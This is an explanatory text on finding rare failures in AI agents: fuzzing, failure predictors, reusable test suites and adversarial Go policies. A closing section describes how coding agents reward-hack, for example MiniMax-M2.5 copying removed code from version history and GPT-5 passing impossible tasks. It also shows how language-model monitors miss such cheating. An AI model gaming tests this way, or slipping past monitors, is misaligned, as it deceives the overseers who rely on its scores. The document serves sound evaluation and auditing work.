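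Every template can find only events that occur in the test set. If the agent in the two-lane game never loses a building in the recorded games, a rule about lost buildings will find nothing, even if the agent would handle the loss badly. Checking another game takes only computing time, so an assessor can include thousands of ordinary games, along with games that have unusual starts or detours into unfamiliar states.

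## Using software to find and sort cases before a person looks

Running more ordinary episodes is a slow way to find rare failures. Software can search for them instead, using the result of each run to decide what to try next, so a person only has to look at the failures it finds.

### Mutating promising starts

*Fuzzing* is a kind of search used in software engineering. A program generates many inputs, runs the software on each, and makes small random changes, or *mutations*, to the most promising ones. For an agent, an input is usually the starting conditions of an episode, such as the ground a walking robot must cross or the positions of the other cars on a road.

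MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, is a widely used example. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, set out how it works:

1. The program draws a pool of random starts, runs the agent from each and records the total reward.
2. It shifts each start slightly and runs the agent again. The difference between the two rewards is the start's *sensitivity*.
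3. It picks a start from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity. If three starts have sensitivities of 10, 30 and 60, it picks them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time.
4. It mutates that start and runs the agent.
5. If the agent fails, the program saves the case. If the agent gets through but earns less than it did from the unmutated start, the new start joins the pool, because a falling reward may mean that a failure is near. The program then returns to step 3.

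MDPFuzz also keeps a start that leads to an unusual sequence of states. It uses a statistical model of earlier sequences to measure how unusual each new one is, on the theory that unfamiliar behaviour is more likely to contain new faults. Pang and colleagues reported that this *coverage guidance* helped find more failures.

Mazouni and Gotlieb could not confirm that. They found several bugs in the original code. In one task, the program stored references to the starts instead of copies, so it later mutated the end of an episode. In another, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. With the bugs fixed, a simpler version without coverage guidance found more failures than the guided version in three of the four original tasks. Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 runs in seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures in every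 task, and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Coverage guidance also more than doubled the running time in all but one task.

Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was landing a spacecraft, where the agent failed from only about 0.5% of starts, the lowest rate of the seven. Mazouni and Gotlieb checked four million evenly spaced starts in this task and found that the failures were clustered, which should have suited a search that explores around promising cases. This is only one task, but the result is discouraging because rare failures are the main reason to search.

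### Many failures of the same kind

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five fuzzing methods, including an updated MDPFuzz. Each method had 12 hours per task. To exclude impossible starts, the researchers counted a failure only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start. They also grouped the failures by how the episode unfolded. The table gives averages over five repetitions for the two harder tasks.

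| Method | Walking robot: failures | Groups | Simulated driving: failures | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz, which seeks varied behaviour | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model, which generates unusual starts with a neural network | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz, which favours novel results | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
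| SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short repetitive runs | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in every task, though its driving results varied widely between repetitions. Random testing came second in the walking task and in a simpler one, mainly because it is fast. It ran about 445,000 walking episodes, while SeqDivFuzz ran only about 7,400 because its own calculations took so long.

For a person who will look at only a dozen failures, the number of groups the failures fall into matters more than the total. Kang and colleagues counted two failures as different if either the start or the course of the episode differed, so thousands of them can come from one fault. MDPFuzz's 291 driving failures fell into two groups, while the 157 from random testing fell into about six. A search that keeps mutating whatever worked last time tends to find the same failure again. An assessor could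 avoid some of this repetition by watching one or two failures from each group, but grouping can't recover the kinds of failure that the search missed.

The methods almost never found failures from the same starts. Kang and colleagues conclude that auditors should combine methods. This seems sensible, but the lack of overlap may be partly an artefact, because when a start consists of dozens of continuous numbers, two searches will rarely hit exactly the same one even if they expose the same fault.

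All six methods also depend on what the researchers define as a failure. The walking robot failed if it fell within 300 steps, so a robot that stood still would have passed. The car failed if it hit something or didn't reach its destination in time, so it could have run a red light without the software recording a failure. MDPFuzz also relies on falling rewards to guide its search, so it has no guidance toward faults that don't lower the reward. Test templates could supply a broader definition of failure, but somebody still has to think of the rules.

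### Learning from earlier versions of the agent

Some agents fail so rarely that there are almost no failures to guide a search. The humanoid agent in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, for example, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They trained their predictor on falls that happened during the agent's training, when it was much worse at standing.

The training software recorded the starting pose of each episode, how far training had progressed, how much randomness the agent was using, and whether the agent fell. A neural network learned from these records to estimate the probability f(x, θ) that version θ of the agent fails from start x. To test the final version, the software draws many random starts, picks the one with the highest estimated risk, and runs the agent only from that start. If the agent succeeds, the software draws a new batch.

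Uesato and colleagues explain why old failures can help by imagining that the risk splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g(x) is how difficult the start is and h(θ) is how prone that version is to failing. Suppose the network needs 50 falls to learn which starts are difficult. The final agent would need about 5.5 million episodes to produce them, but an earlier version that fell 100 times as often would need only 55,000. The network may badly misjudge how reliable the final version is, but this hardly matters for the search. An error in h(θ) changes the estimated risk of every start by the same factor, so the riskiest start stays at the top.

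Random testing took an expected 77 hours to find a fall, while the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training. In a driving simulator, finding a crash took a median of 5 episodes with the predictor and 1,000 with random testing. Estimating the crash rate to within a factor of three took 750 episodes instead of 11,000. These improvements are far larger than those in the fuzzing benchmark, where MDPFuzz at best slightly more than doubled the share of runs that ended in failure. This is partly because the benchmark's agents failed in 1% to 7% of random episodes, which left less room for improvement.

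The approach assumes that the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. That could easily be wrong for behaviour learned late in training. For example, a humanoid that learns to recover its balance with a quick sideways step may start tripping over its own feet. Earlier versions never took that step, so they could not have failed this way. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the new failures look nothing like the old ones.

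The assumption seems to have held in their two tasks. The predictor-based estimates came close to the true failure rates, which they measured with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. If the predictor had given very low risks to a large share of the real failures, the estimates would have been unreliable. But an auditor who could run 20 million episodes would have little need for a predictor, so in practice the assumption will often go unchecked. An outside auditor would also need the developer's training records.

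### Test cases that work for several agents

Since every retrained agent needs a new audit, it would help to have test cases that don't have to be found again each time. The method in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* selects them by running a whole set of trained policies from every candidate start. With m policies,

difficulty = (number of policies that fail) / m,

unless all of them fail, in which case the difficulty is zero. With 15 policies, a start that defeats 14 scores 0.93, and one that defeats all 15 scores nothing, because it may be impossible.

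To keep the cases varied, the software places each start on a grid. One axis measures how much the policies' episodes differ from one another, and the other measures how decisive the policies are at the start. The software keeps only the most difficult start in each square.

The researchers tried this on four small video games and checked the results with 20 other policies. When tested on cases that MDPFuzz had found by making a single policy fail, the other policies failed 88% of them in Space Invaders but only 24% in Breakout. Using 15 policies to select from the same cases raised the failure rate by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game.

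The method also showed how many of the original failures may have been unavoidable. In Space Invaders, only 38% of the cases that MDPFuzz found had been solved by at least one policy. Some of the rest may have been solvable, but an assessor who watched them without this check could have blamed the agent for losing unwinnable games.

The grid helped most in Space Invaders as well. The 2,500 most difficult starts led to only about 2 different situations per test case, compared with about 31 for the starts chosen with the grid. In Breakout the grid slightly reduced variety, so its two axes don't suit every task.

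These tests counted a failure only if the game ended within ten steps, which excludes mistakes that take longer to matter. The researchers also trained all 15 policies in the same way, which makes the policies more likely to share faults. If a shared fault makes them all fail from the same start, the method treats that start as impossible and discards it. Kang and colleagues' check with a second agent has the same weakness. Research on the game of Go shows that very strong programs can share a serious fault that human players don't have.

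### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. The researchers froze a copy of it and trained a second program solely to beat that copy. This opponent could feed any position into KataGo's neural network to predict its reply. It practised first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

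The first weakness the search found was close to a technicality. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The opponent left some stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if the game were settled. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game with the opponent ahead. This win met the search's measure of success, but it reveals little about KataGo's skill at Go. Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early and searched again.

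The second search found a more serious fault. The opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo apparently does not detect the danger until it is too late. The opponent won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent otherwise plays terribly and loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

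Ordinary games would rarely reveal this fault. In self-play, neither side tries to set up the ring, and strong human players had no reason to try a strategy that looks so bad. An assessor could watch thousands of KataGo's games against professionals and correctly conclude that it nearly always wins.

How much the fault matters depends on how people will use the agent. If a program plays for money against strangers, someone is likely to exploit it. A warehouse robot has no opponents, so a failure that requires a long series of deliberate moves may never happen. Wang and colleagues' opponent at least had to follow the normal rules of the game, so every position it reached could come up in real play.

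### Repairs that pass only the old tests

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later examined three kinds of repair for the ring fault and trained new opponents against each.

| Repair | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo practises from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, with more practice (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
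| Nine rounds of training against ever newer opponents | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first and third repairs worked well against the opponents they were designed for. After nine rounds, for example, KataGo usually beat every opponent it had trained against. But new opponents still won by capturing rings, which differed in size and shape in ways that Tseng and colleagues say matter little to a human defender. One opponent also found an unrelated fault in the December 2023 version, which would give away two stones for no reason and lose an important part of the board.

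The repairs did make the faults harder to exploit. Against the version from the nine rounds, one new opponent won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed opponent took little computing, and they think that training against a large enough variety might work. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Their results cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024, and a later version would need its own search for faults.

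If an agent fails a reusable test suite, an auditor knows it still has a known problem, but passing doesn't show that the problem is gone, because the developer may have fixed only the particular cases in the suite.

A new search that finds nothing can also mislead. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the newly trained opponents did rather badly, as if KataGo had become robust. But the opponent from the final round also beat those versions of KataGo, which suggests that the earlier searches had got stuck. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that outside Go, too, search settings that defeat one defence often fail against another. Its researchers therefore tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers. In one comparison, ranking agents by their average or median score put an agent with catastrophic failures ahead of one with none.

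Repairs can also introduce new failures. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the failures from each testing method, then tested each retrained robot with all six methods. After retraining on QDFuzz's failures, QDFuzz found 42% fewer failures than before, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures improved the robot by every measure. Even that robot failed from 1.6% of random starts, the same rate as before, and the original robot had succeeded from most of those starts.

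### Sorting the records of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text and issuing commands, for instance to read a file or run a program. Developers increasingly train such agents with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding them when their code passes tests. The agents can then learn *reward hacking*, which means getting the reward without doing the task. The record of an agent's actions usually contains evidence of this, but a single task can take many commands, and an evaluation may include hundreds of tasks.

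Auditors can have another language model search the records. Tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout do this for behaviour that an investigator has described in advance. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for the earlier stage, when nobody yet knows what to look for. The tool compares records across models and tasks, because one model's way of cheating will often be missing from other models' records, or from its own records on other tasks.

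Hodoscope first has a language model describe every action in about 20 words, covering what the agent did and why. The description leaves out names of files and projects, so that searching for a function looks the same in any codebase. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then places all the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. For each group of records g, it calculates at every point p

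difference = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p.

Suppose one model's actions have a density of 0.30 in one area of the map, while those of three other models have densities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0. The other three average 0.03, so the difference is 0.27, and Hodoscope colours the area red. If all four models had a density of 0.30, the difference would be zero, however strange the behaviour was. A reviewer clicks on points in the red areas, reads the original commands, and decides whether anything is wrong. For reviewers who prefer a list, the tool ranks actions by this difference and by their distance from actions already listed, to avoid near-duplicates.

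The most important discovery concerned Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the test's designers removed from real software projects. The designers had left the projects' version history in place, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was finding the original code there and copying it. On the map, its commands for browsing the history formed a distinctive cluster. After the designers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and it took almost four times as long. The scores of four other models fell by about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the other four models lost about two each. Some of the loss for those four could be ordinary variation between runs.

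Zhong and colleagues used two known cases to measure how much reading the tool saves. In one, a model called iQuest-Coder had looked up answers in the version history of another coding test. In the other, GPT-5 attempted ImpossibleBench tasks, which nobody can solve honestly, so any run that passes must have cheated. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer would read, up to and including the first clear example of cheating.

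| Records | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| iQuest-Coder on SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

Removing the short descriptions raised the figure for iQuest-Coder from 3 to 31, probably because actions then clustered by project instead of by purpose. Using older, cheaper language models made little difference.

These figures measure how soon an example appears, not whether a reviewer would recognise it. Zhong and colleagues decided which actions counted by using scripts that already contained a description of the cheating. In the case studies, they did the reviewing themselves and took less than ten minutes for each. Someone less familiar with coding agents might see nothing wrong with a command that opens the version history.

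A comparison also can't reveal behaviour that all the groups share. If all the models had copied from the version history equally often, that part of the map would have looked unremarkable, though comparing the same models on a different test might still have exposed the copying. A comparison can miss very rare behaviour too, because a few actions from one run may not form a visible cluster. The cheating in these records was not especially rare, at about 1% of GPT-5's actions and 2% of iQuest-Coder's.

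### Checking the automatic reader

The map would be unnecessary if a language model could reliably judge the records itself. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the version-history commands and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report that explained the exploit. This is a single example, but it shows that an automatic reader can miss a kind of cheating that nobody has described to it. Unlike a tired human reviewer, it may miss that cheating in every record.

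To check a reader, researchers need records they already know to be honest or cheating. ImpossibleBench supplies such records, and Zhong and colleagues used it to test four models as readers. They gave each model instructions to look for cheating and a scale for scoring it. They then repeated the test after adding six examples of cheating they had found with Hodoscope. The first measure in the table is the chance that the reader gives a cheating record a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Guessing would score 50%. The second is the share of cheating records the reader catches at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

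| Reader | Ranks a cheating record higher | With examples | Catches at 5% false alarms | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 71% | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 91% | 91% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97% | 93% | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped the two weaker readers but made the best one miss three times as many cheating records. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the best reader concentrated on the patterns in the examples and relied less on its own reasoning. They could see the harm only because they had the right answers. Because a sensible-looking change to the instructions can make a reader worse, an auditor should repeat the check after every change to the instructions or the model.

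Even the best result leaves people with a lot to read. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 records involve cheating. Software that catches 86% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest records will flag 581 records, of which 86 are real cases. A person then has to read nearly seven flagged records for each real case.

The 14 cases that the reader missed are harder to deal with, because they are scattered among 9,419 records that nobody was going to open. If a person reads 300 of those records at random, the chance of finding at least one missed case is about 36%. Finding none would still be useful, because it would limit the share of missed cases to about 1%, provided the person would recognise one. Reading a random sample is also one of the few ways to discover a kind of cheating absent from the records used to check the reader.
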